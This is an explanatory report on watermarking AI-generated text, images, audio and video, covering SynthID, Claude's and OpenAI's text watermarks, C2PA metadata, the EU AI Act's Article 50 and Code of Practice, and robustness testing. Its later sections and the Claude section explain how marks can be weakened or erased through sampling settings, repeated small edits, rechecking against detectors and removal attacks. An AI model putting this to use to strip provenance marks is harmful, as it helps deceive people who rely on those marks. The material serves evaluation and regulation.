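The model writes "grey", whose three scores average 0.67. To check a text, the detector computes every token's scores and averages them. The average should be close to 0.5 without a watermark and higher with one. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the language model.

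Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion entrants, but the software can calculate the effect on the probabilities directly instead. Extra rounds add evidence, but each one leaves less randomness in the choice of token, so later rounds contribute less.

With two entrants per match, words win as often, on average over many seeds, as the model's probabilities require, because when two different words meet, each is equally likely to have the higher score. With more entrants per match, the watermark is stronger, but unlikely words win more often than those probabilities require. SynthID-Text also marks a given run of four tokens only once per reply, because repeating the same bias could trap the model in a loop.

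| Scheme | What the key determines | Effect on the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | A number between 0 and 1 for each candidate | None on average; only the source of randomness changes |
| Green list | Which half of the vocabulary gets a boost | Green tokens become more likely |
| SynthID-Text, two per match | Each candidate's score in each round | None on average; only the source of randomness changes |
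| SynthID-Text, more than two per match | The same | Changes them, in return for a stronger mark |

### Entropy and short texts

All these schemes depend on entropy, a measure of how much choice the model has at each step. Entropy in bits is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the candidates, where p is each candidate's probability. The four weather words have an entropy of about 1.65 bits. If one word has a probability of 99.9% and another has the remaining 0.1%, the entropy is about 0.01 bits.

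In the first round of a SynthID-Text tournament, the winner scores 1 three times out of four when two different words are paired, but only half the time when a word is paired with itself. With the weather words, the winner therefore scores 1 about 66% of the time. With the word that has a 99.9% probability, it scores 1 50.05% of the time, which a detector could hardly distinguish from chance.

A model has little choice of words when it states a fact. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, in which "Mathematica" is the only right next word. Code often has to be exact too, although its comments leave more freedom. Proofreading also leaves little choice, because the model mostly copies the author's words and chooses only the corrections.

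A short text is difficult for a different reason, since it offers few tokens to count. The length that the green-list test needs to reach z = 4 depends heavily on how green the text is:

| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 45 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

A fraudulent text message of 30 words would usually be too short to check for a watermark. The EU's code of practice requires providers to mark text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Even 200 tokens may be too few for low-entropy text, such as a list of account details.

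### The effect on quality

ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, objects that a watermark will sometimes lead a model to choose a less precise word. This is a fair criticism of the green list, but a weaker one of Aaronson's scheme or the two-way tournament, because they choose the less precise word only as often as ordinary random sampling would.

Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affected the quality of responses from Gemini, its chatbot. It sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference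 in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. On a model with 7 billion parameters, watermarking increased the time per token by 0.57%.

The Gemini test is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark. But thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of quality, and an average over all requests could hide a loss in one kind of work, such as programming. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. The detector did little better than guessing on code, so the watermark offers little benefit there to weigh against even a small loss.

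### Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of randomness and adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but Nemecek and colleagues note that it has not released the matching outputs, with and without the watermark, that outsiders would need to check this.

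Models launched on or after August 2 were the first to carry the watermark. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3. Users cannot turn the watermark off. Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit watermarking by region.

Six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings. These are temperature, which raises or lowers the chance of picking the most likely tokens, and top_k and top_p, which exclude unlikely tokens. Developers change such settings for ordinary reasons and could weaken the watermark by accident, but a fraudster with direct access to one of these models could also do it deliberately.

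Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. The published SynthID-Text method doesn't embed such information either. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and then identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches its watermark. No outside test could rule this out, so users have to trust Anthropic until an independent auditor can check how the company assigns keys.

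In December the detector was in private preview for groups such as regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Selected businesses could also use it to check their own Claude outputs where the AI Act requires that. A bank that wants to check an email from a stranger doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, so it might have to ask one that has access, such as the police, to run the check.

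In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for signs of the watermark without the key or the detector. He asked Claude models to write the start of a sentence and a 40-digit number, then choose one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit. If a key and the preceding tokens determined the choice, each last digit should push the model towards the same fruit regardless of how the sentence began.

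In Desyatirikov's September test, the share of replies naming the most popular fruit varied with the last digit by 57 percentage points on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. It varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, which did not yet have the watermark. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on certain digits, so Desyatirikov had to call the result inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An open model without any watermark also showed a 59-point variation in the same kind of test, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

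The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic added Sonnet 5 to its list of watermarked models. Sonnet 5's variation on the same prompts, without any refusals, rose from 12 points to 47, and its pattern closely followed Fable's. A natural preference for certain digits would not explain this change in an existing model. Haiku 4.5, also added to the list, still showed almost no effect, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. The results suggest that several Claude models share keys, but they don't show whether all customers do.

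### Marks on people's own writing

Many of the complaints came from people who write their own text and use Claude to tidy it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up or translate a press release could put an AI signature on it. According to Revolgy's *Claude's hidden AI watermark*, the angriest responses came from people who used Claude only for proofreading.

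Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected, though Anthropic's support page still warns that proofread text can carry a mark. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

Both statements can be true, because the result depends on how much Claude rewrites. As a rough illustration using the green-list test, suppose a press release has 1,000 tokens and 65% of the tokens Claude chooses are green. If Claude changes 50 tokens, the expected z-score is about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. If it rewrites half the text, the score is about 4.7, and the detector would normally flag it. People who ask for a proofread are therefore fairly unlikely to be flagged, but "make this sound better" can leave a detectable watermark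 in text whose ideas and research are entirely the author's own.

The flag would be accurate in such a case, since a match shows only that Claude was probably involved. But a teacher or employer could do harm by treating the flag as proof that the person had not done the work. Someone writing in a second language may need heavier editing and so face this risk more often. Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for holding back its text watermark. They also report that no provider has published detection results for different groups of users.

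### OpenAI, Google and other providers

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. It published the method and released an open-source version, but people have to apply to use its detector, and Aaronson complains that the company grants access too sparingly. The detector is therefore of little use to the many university colleagues who have asked him for a way to check students' essays.

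OpenAI resisted watermarking text for longer. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson explained that the company had worried from the start about a simple website for checking text, because attackers might use it to edit and recheck a text until the mark disappeared. In August 2026, OpenAI's marking efforts still concentrated on images and audio, according to Axios.

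OpenAI changed course on October 5, when *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a text watermark and described the technology as early and significantly limited. The company planned to add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers elsewhere can choose to turn it on for text they generate through the API, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI is offering its detector to researchers first.

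OpenAI's method, textGrain, sets an entropy budget. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), this means the key can determine only a set fraction of the model's choice at each step, and the rest stays random. This should preserve more variety between replies than a scheme in which the key determines the whole choice, but it also leaves less evidence for the detector. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches such as SynthID. OpenAI also found in its own tests that editing can weaken the watermark.

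Meta and Microsoft are among the roughly 190 organisations that have signed the EU's code of practice. The code allows watermarking as one way to mark content, so signing it doesn't mean that a company watermarks its text.

Each detector recognises only watermarks made with its own provider's key, so the bank's security team would have to run the same email through every provider's detector. Each check would add a chance of a false match. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 in 10,000 human-written texts, about 1 in 1,000 human-written emails would match at least one detector.

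Watermarking is harder to enforce on open-weight models. All the schemes described here add the watermark when the software picks a token, after the model has computed the token probabilities. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

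## Marking images, audio, video and files, and what the law requires

An image has far more room for a watermark than text does. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, each between 0 and 255, and few viewers would notice if most of them changed by one or two. Software can add a watermark to a finished picture or build it in while the model generates the picture. It can also attach a signed note to the file without changing the picture. The EU's AI Act now makes marking compulsory, which for most images means both a watermark and a signed note.

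### Adding a mark to a finished image

Google's SynthID marks images differently from text. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks a picture after a model has generated it, so the same system can serve many models. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels, and a second, the decoder, checks for those changes later.

Developers usually train such a pair together:

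1. The encoder hides a random string of bits in a picture.
2. Software damages the marked copy, for example by cropping, shrinking or compressing it.
3. The decoder tries to read the bits from the damaged copy.
4. The training software adjusts both networks to make the mark less visible and the decoder's reading more accurate.

The two aims in the last step conflict, so the training minimises a weighted sum:

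loss = V(x, x′) + λ × B(m, m′)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the marked one, and V measures how different they look. m is the hidden string, m′ is the decoder's reading of it, and B measures the errors. A larger λ makes the mark easier to read but easier to see.

Training on deliberately damaged copies helps the mark survive everyday handling. A screenshot redraws the picture as new pixels, often at a different size, and re-saving a JPEG compresses it again. A decoder trained on resized and compressed copies can normally still read the mark. Cropping is harder to survive because it removes part of the mark. The encoder therefore learns to spread the mark over the whole picture, but a small enough piece will contain too little of it to read.

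SynthID marks every frame of a video, which helps when someone cuts out a short clip. For sound, it converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment, marks that picture, and converts it back into sound.

The encoder is a separate program from the model, so a provider can improve it without retraining the model. But as with text, anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the encoder out.

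### Building the mark into the generator

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Many do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a final stage turns into pixels.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, build the watermark into that final stage. They train an encoder and decoder as above, then discard the encoder. They keep the decoder fixed and fine-tune the final stage until every picture it produces decodes to the same 48-bit string. The generator then marks its output without a separate step.

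To check a picture, the decoder reads 48 bits and counts how many match the provider's string. An unmarked picture should match about 24 by chance. If the bits behave like independent coin tosses and the detector flags pictures with at least 41 matches, it will flag about one unmarked picture in 3 million. If someone crops and re-saves a marked picture and the decoder misreads five bits, the other 43 still match and the detector flags the picture. If heavier editing spoils ten bits, only 38 match and the detector misses the picture. The provider could lower the threshold to 38, but the detector would then flag about one unmarked picture in 32,000. A platform that checked 10 million unmarked pictures a day would get about 300 false matches instead of about three.

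Stable Signature makes a watermark somewhat harder to avoid on open-weight models, because a user can't remove it by deleting a line of code. The user can still fine-tune the model's final stage again or replace it with an unmarked one.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to mark the noise from which an image generator starts. Software uses a Fourier transform to express the noise as a sum of waves, writes a secret ring-shaped pattern into it, and converts the result back into noise. The generator then turns that noise into a picture as usual. To check a picture, the software runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then measures how closely the rings match the secret pattern. Rotating the picture does little to hide the pattern, because a ring looks the same after a rotation.

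Tree-Ring needs no extra training, but detecting its watermark requires running the generator backwards, which takes much more computation than reading bits with a small decoder. Whoever checks the image also needs the model. The method therefore suits a provider with its own detection service better than a newspaper that wants to check pictures on a laptop.

### Signing the file

Signed metadata is a note inside the file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies often show it to the public under the name Content Credentials. A generator that follows the standard does the following:

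1. It writes statements about the picture, such as that an AI model made it, which tool was used and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture's data and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the whole record with a private key and includes a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
4. It stores the record in the file.

Anyone can check the record without a secret. If somebody has changed the picture, its hash will no longer match, and if somebody has changed the statements, the signature check will fail. The check doesn't use a statistical threshold, so accidental matches are practically impossible.

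The note is easy to separate from the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without the note. Software that doesn't support the standard may drop the note when it re-saves or crops the picture. An editing program that does support it can sign a new record that describes the crop and refers to the earlier record.

| Method | Screenshot | Re-save | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder, as in SynthID | Normally survives | Normally survives | Survives unless little of the picture is left |
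| Stable Signature | Normally survives | Normally survives | Survives unless little of the picture is left |
| Tree-Ring | Normally survives | Normally survives | Weaker, because the software has to estimate the noise from part of a picture |
| C2PA metadata | Lost | Survives if the software supports it | Survives if the software supports it and signs the change |

The table describes ordinary handling. Somebody who sets out to destroy a watermark has better tools than a crop.

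A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have been wrong. A photographer could point a C2PA camera at a screen and get a correctly signed photograph of an AI-generated picture. A missing record is even weaker evidence of a file's origin, because most files have never had one. The standard allows a watermark to carry a code that points to a stored copy of the record, so a checker can recover the record from a screenshot.

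### Who uses the marks

Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google to spread watermarking tools that use SynthID, Google's watermark. OpenAI applies SynthID to images made in ChatGPT, and has also attached C2PA metadata to them since 2024.

Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues. The following month, Google put the total at over 20 billion pieces of content. Counting video by the frame inflates a total, since one minute at 24 frames a second adds 1,440. Neither figure shows what share of AI images carries a mark or how often people check for one.

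### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had a grace period, which expired on December 2 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers don't have to mark content generated before August 2.

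The provider of the AI system has this duty, even if another company made the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers a generative app under its own name counts as a provider. The maker of the fraudster's writing app is therefore a provider for this purpose, although it is a deployer of another company's model. It may rely on the model company's watermark, but it must still show that the watermark meets the rules.

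The Act's four adjectives are hard to translate into technical measures. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets out what a provider has to do to meet them. Six independent experts led the work. The Code came out on June 10, 2026, and signing it is voluntary. By November 18, according to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

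The Code is legally voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission suggests that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

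Within the Code, "will" introduces something a signatory must do, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce options.

| Subject | What signatories must do | What is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs | Add signed metadata and an invisible watermark | Record the provider, the system, the time and the kind of edit |
| Free-form text, such as a chat reply | Add a watermark if the text is longer than 200 tokens | Log the output so that people can check text against it later |
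| Marks already on a user's material | Make best efforts to keep the metadata, and forbid its removal in the terms of use | Preserve metadata on the signatory's own platform or search engine |
| Detection | Offer a detector for every kind of mark used | Build it into other platforms; try to recognise unmarked AI content |
| Testing | Test before release and regularly afterwards | Bring in independent experts and red teams |
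| Interoperability | Adopt a shared way to find or use detectors by February 2, 2027 | Help to develop common standards |

### Two layers, or one

The Code requires two layers for most media because no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. A signed record is precise but easily lost, while a watermark lasts longer but can only be detected statistically. For a video with sound, the provider must mark both the pictures and the soundtrack. A signatory may later use a single technique if it proves to the authorities that the technique works at least as well.

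One layer of marking is enough for some systems inside physical products, such as a car's navigation system, if technical barriers keep the output from leaving the product. It is also enough for free-form text, which has nowhere to store metadata. A paragraph may therefore need only a watermark in a chat window, but both a watermark and a signed record once the user exports it as a Word document. The signed record is lost if the user then copies the paragraph into an email.

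AFME, a trade association for financial firms, raised this problem in its response to the draft guidelines. It pointed out that banks turn AI text into PDFs and insert it into emails, and asked how providers would make sure that at least one mark survived such steps. The final Code includes changes of file format among the ordinary edits that marks should withstand, as far as is technically feasible. Providers are therefore responsible for testing marks against these changes, but some marks may still be lost.

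The 200-token limit reflects what text watermarks can currently do, and Bontcheva and colleagues expect it to fall.

Two further techniques, fingerprinting and logging, are optional. A content fingerprint is a short code computed from an image or recording. Unlike an ordinary hash, it stays similar after small changes to the content. Logging, in the Code's sense, means keeping a searchable copy of the output itself, usually text. Neither is enough on its own to meet the requirements. A provider that uses them must record only outputs, explain its policy, and give users control over what it stores and for how long.

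The Code also states that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts, so a provider could meet every marking requirement and have no record of who asked for a picture. That is sensible for a law about informing the public, but compliance with Article 50 does not ensure that a provider has an audit log adequate for investigating abuse.

### Who can use the detectors, and at what price

A watermark without a detector doesn't satisfy the Act. Signatories must provide a published specification, downloadable software or an online service so that people can check whether content came from their systems.

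The public must have access to a detector for any content it may see. The main exception is free-form text. Because unreliable results could mislead people, providers may limit text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need. This restriction should end once text detection becomes reliable enough. For now, the bank's security team should find it easier to check a fake photograph of an employee than the email it came with.

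Detection must normally be free. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who makes a very large number of requests, if running the detector is expensive. It can't charge the authorities, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society organisations, however many requests they make.

Users must also be able to download a digitally signed result that includes the time, the identity of the detector and a hash of the content. If a newspaper and a politician later disagree about a picture, the newspaper can use this result to show which file it checked and when. The result must also indicate whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, where the provider can tell.

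When a provider replaces a detector, the new one must still detect old marks. If the provider closes down, it must give the detector to the authorities. Otherwise, a bankrupt image company could leave behind years of pictures whose marks nobody could detect.

### Tests without a pass mark

The Code asks providers to measure error rates on marked and unmarked content of different lengths, sizes and subjects. They must repeat the measurements after ordinary changes, including recompression, screenshots, crops, rotations and paraphrasing. They must also consider what happens when someone prints and scans a picture, or plays a recording aloud and records it again. A separate assessment covers people who deliberately remove, alter or copy marks.

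The Code requires "low error rates" without giving a number. There are no official benchmarks yet, so signatories use internal ones and industry practice, subject to review by the authorities. One company could report a robust watermark after testing crops that keep 90% of the picture, and another after testing crops that keep 30%. A fair comparison requires the true positive rate after each kind of edit, measured on the same files and at the same false positive rate.

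A fixed threshold might be so high that it rules out text watermarks altogether, or so low that image companies have no reason to improve. The Code instead expects providers to keep up with the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as accepted good practice, not the latest experimental research. This standard is flexible, but it leaves companies and regulators more room to disagree about what it requires.

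### One place to check

Somebody with a suspicious picture doesn't know whose detector to try. The metadata standards already let any compatible program read a signed record. For watermarks, Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until February 2, 2027 to adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a standard interface that sends a request to the relevant detectors and returns results in a form other programs can read;
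- a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector;
- a joint detector run by several signatories and open to others;
- another method that achieves comparable interoperability.

Running ten companies' detectors on one file increases the chance of a false match. A signpost would reduce that chance because only one detector would need to run. But a mark that everybody can find is also easier to study and attack, and if it is lost, it should still be possible to check for the main watermark directly. The Code therefore requires that the shared solution not weaken other watermarks or create new opportunities for misuse. A joint detector is simpler for the public, but its false positive rate depends on all the detectors behind it.

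The deadline is close, but 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported on December 2 that the EU was still drafting common marking standards and detailed rules for interoperable detection.

### Editing and other exceptions

Article 50(2) doesn't apply when an AI system helps with standard editing or leaves the substance of the user's material largely unchanged. The non-binding guidelines give examples.

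| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and making minor improvements in style | Rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye or blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Brightening a picture slightly or making a black-and-white one colour | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
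| Reducing noise in a recording | Imitating a particular person's voice |

Claude's translations carry a full text watermark, which goes further than the guidelines ask in the translation example. The exception is therefore not the reason a press officer's translation is marked. Anthropic probably does this because a model that picks words one at a time has no simple switch between "minor polishing" and "rewriting", and marking everything is safer than guessing wrong.

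Some of the image examples are also debatable. The guidelines treat deleting a background as a minor alteration, but a background may show where the photograph was taken. Their general test, applied case by case, is whether the change affects meaning, style or intent. A company that edits millions of pictures automatically will have to turn that judgement into rules.

Other outputs fall outside the duty altogether, including source code and its comments, image captions, and an agent's written reasoning, clicks and web requests. Messages between agents are also exempt if no person sees them, but text that reaches a person needs a mark. This largely answers another question from AFME, which asked whether every agent in a chain had to mark its text or only the last one.

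The duty to mark AI-generated content applies to finished systems, even those built on a model whose weights were published under an open-source licence. A company that builds an image app on such a model, for example, must mark the app's pictures. The duty doesn't directly cover the model itself, though the European Commission encourages its publisher to include a watermark.

A mark doesn't make content lawful either. Since December 2, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, whether or not they mark their output.

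### Marks that people don't see

The marks required by Article 50(2) are readable only by machines, so a person scrolling past a fake video won't notice them. Article 50(4) of the Act separately requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video of existing people, places or events. Deployers must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

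The Code sets out how these labels should look and sound. A picture needs a clear "AI" icon, a video needs one at the start and again after interruptions, and an audio deepfake needs a spoken notice at the beginning. The EU tested several icons in different countries. People noticed all of them, but the versions with an added word such as "modified" were clearly easier to understand. The final icons therefore include the words "AI generated" or "AI modified".

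The main gap is private use. The labelling duty doesn't bind someone acting in a purely personal capacity, and the guidelines give the example of a person who posts deepfakes on social media. The provider must still put a hidden mark in them. But the platform is not a deployer merely because it shows the video, and the European Commission can only encourage it under Article 50 to preserve the mark and tell viewers. (The largest platforms have separate duties to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act.)

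The Act requires that people receive the information by the time they first see the content. For hidden marks, the guidelines interpret this as the moment when someone opens a detector to check the content. This is probably the only workable reading for a provider that doesn't control where its pictures go, but it means that the duty does least for people who don't check because they suspect nothing.

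There is some evidence that platforms fail to pass the information on. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description. The test used only one video, and the EU's marking rules did not yet apply, but it illustrates how a file can carry a signed record at upload that never helps the viewer. A better test would upload many files to every major platform and record separately whether the platform kept the mark and whether users noticed a label.

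Massin warns that too many overlapping AI labels and legal notices could confuse people. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but the concern is reasonable. If every photograph with a tidied background carries a label, people may stop noticing the label on a fake speech. The exception for standard editing reduces this risk, as does limiting visible labels mainly to deepfakes.

### Privacy and small firms

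A watermark could in principle carry a customer's number, but the European Commission advises providers not to process information about the creator for marking purposes, because Article 50(2) concerns how content was made, not who made it. Under the Code, providers should also leave private information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. This protects a dissident who uses an image generator, but it also means that a compliant mark won't lead the police directly to a fraudster.

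Detectors raise a privacy problem because people may upload confidential documents or intimate photographs to check them. Under the Code, the provider must delete the file immediately after the check and can't use it for training, but may keep limited traffic data to prevent abuse. Running the detector on the user's device would avoid the upload, but the provider could then no longer limit how often an attacker rechecks an edited file.

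Small companies may find all this expensive. The guidelines treat technical feasibility as an objective question, so a start-up can't claim that a method is infeasible just because it has few engineers. It may cite costs only in narrow cases where the mark would do little good. It is more practical for a small company to use a model provider's watermark, a shared detector and the supplier's test results, and to keep its own paperwork in proportion to its size.

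According to the European Commission, about half of the organisations that had signed the Code by the end of July were small and new companies. This suggests that the Code is manageable for some such companies. It is weaker evidence about those that didn't sign, because a company that found the requirements impossible would probably not have signed.

### China, California and India

Other governments have divided these duties differently. China did so in its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, California in its AI Transparency Act, which it amended in October 2025, and India in rules it added to its regulations for online intermediaries in February 2026.

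| Place | Start date | Visible label | Hidden mark | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | August 2, 2026; December 2 for existing systems | Deployers label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Required for images, audio, video and text | Encouraged to preserve marks and inform viewers |
| China | September 1, 2025 | Required on content that could mislead the public | Metadata required; watermark encouraged | Must check for metadata and label what they find |
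| California | August 2, 2026; January 1, 2027 for large platforms | Large providers must offer users the option | Required from large providers for images, audio and video | Large platforms must show available provenance data |
| India | February 20, 2026 | Required on synthetic images, audio and video | Metadata with an identifier, where technically feasible | Large platforms must ask uploaders and check their answers |

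California's law covers providers with more than a million monthly users. It leaves out text, where watermarks are least reliable. It requires the hidden mark to convey the provider's name, the system, the time and a unique identifier. The EU's Code only encourages providers to record most of those details.

The laws differ most clearly in what platforms must do. China and India require them to look for synthetic content and label it, and California will require large ones to display the provenance data they receive. These duties address the failure in The Washington Post's test more directly than Article 50 does. They also give platforms more power over what people post, and a platform relying on an unreliable detector could label a real photograph as AI-generated.

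Under China's measures, a provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months.

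## Testing whether a watermark survives editing and forgery

Robustness is how well a detector still finds a watermark after someone has changed the content. The EU's Code of Practice sets no minimum for it, so buyers and regulators have to judge each provider's claim. A robustness figure means little without the false positive rate, a limit on how much the editing may damage the content, and a description of who is editing and why.

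### Fixing the error rate and the quality limit

The false positive rate comes first because a vendor could truthfully report very different detection rates for the same watermark by choosing different thresholds. In the green-list example, randomly replacing 40% of the tokens in a 200-token email lowered the average z-score to about 1.5. A threshold of 1.645, which wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts, would still catch about 45% of such emails. A threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about 1 in 30,000, would catch fewer than 1%.

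Testers also need enough unmarked material to confirm the false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms, the upper limit on its true rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts tested. A detector that flags none of 500 human-written texts could therefore still have a false positive rate as high as 0.6%. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 texts with no false alarms.

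The unmarked material should include the kinds of pictures people argue about. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. Five cases don't give an error rate, but even rare errors about politicians' photographs can do a lot of damage.

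Testers should examine the whole checking service as well as the watermark. The Intercept (2026) checked one image repeatedly for Google's SynthID watermark in January, and the third result contradicted the first. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Google's Gemini chatbot seemed to mix up SynthID results for different files in the same chat. The underlying detector may have worked correctly in such cases, but a wrong answer from the service still misleads the user.

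Anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the picture, so a tester should decide in advance how far an attacked picture may differ from the original, and count a removal as successful only if the picture stays within that limit. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) point out in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that the same picture must both defeat the detector and keep its quality. If an attack defeats the detector on half the pictures and preserves the quality of half, multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of 25%, but the actual rate is zero if the halves don't overlap.

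### Three levels of editing

| Level | Typical changes | Who makes them | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processing | Compression, resizing, screenshots, new file formats | Apps and platforms, often automatically | Catch rate after each change, and after several in a row |
| Casual editing | Filters, heavier crops, rewording, mixing with one's own writing | Someone who wants a better picture or text | Catch rate for different amounts of editing |
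| Deliberate attack | Anything that stays within the quality limit | Someone who wants to hide where the content came from | Success rate, with the attacker's knowledge, effort and access to the detector |

A watermark can do very well at the first level and fail at the third. Developers train decoders to cope with everyday damage such as compression. An attacker looks for the change that damages the watermark most and the picture least, and the decoder may not have been trained on anything like it.

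*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) tests four image watermarks related to Tree-Ring, a kind that generally resists ordinary distortion well. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that a marked image scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After a deliberate removal attack, the AUC for all four was below 0.1.

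Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that Google fully released its SynthID image and video detector on October 7. This helps newspapers and the public, but it also lets attackers check results, so a test that assumes the attacker never sees the detector's answer no longer fits SynthID.

### Why repeated small changes can erase any mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't remove it without significantly harming the content's quality. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

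- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long enough series of them can lead to almost any other good answer.

The proof is easiest to follow with an essay. Many different essays would earn the same grade. The detector must rarely flag essays that its model did not write, so only a small share of these good essays can count as watermarked. The attacker starts with a watermarked one and makes small changes, undoing any that make the essay worse. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice from all the good essays, so the detector is very unlikely to flag it. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which scheme the provider uses.

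A rough calculation shows how editing removes the evidence of a watermark. If 200 changes each replace one randomly chosen token in the 200-token email with a z-score of 4.24, about 37% of the original tokens remain, because some positions change several times and others never change. But each token's colour also depends on the token before it, and both survive at only about 13% of positions. The expected z-score is then about 0.6, too low to distinguish from chance.

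The final essay may make different points from the first, whereas a paraphrase has to preserve the meaning. The proof assumes that the attacker needs only an equally good answer, which is realistic for a student or a spammer. An attacker who needs a particular message can make keeping it part of the quality judgement, but fewer changes will then be acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues tried the approach on three text watermarks, using a small open model. A stronger model compared the original and altered texts, scoring +1 for a strong preference for the altered text, −1 for a strong preference for the original, and 0 otherwise.

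| Watermark | Average z-score before | After | Quality comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
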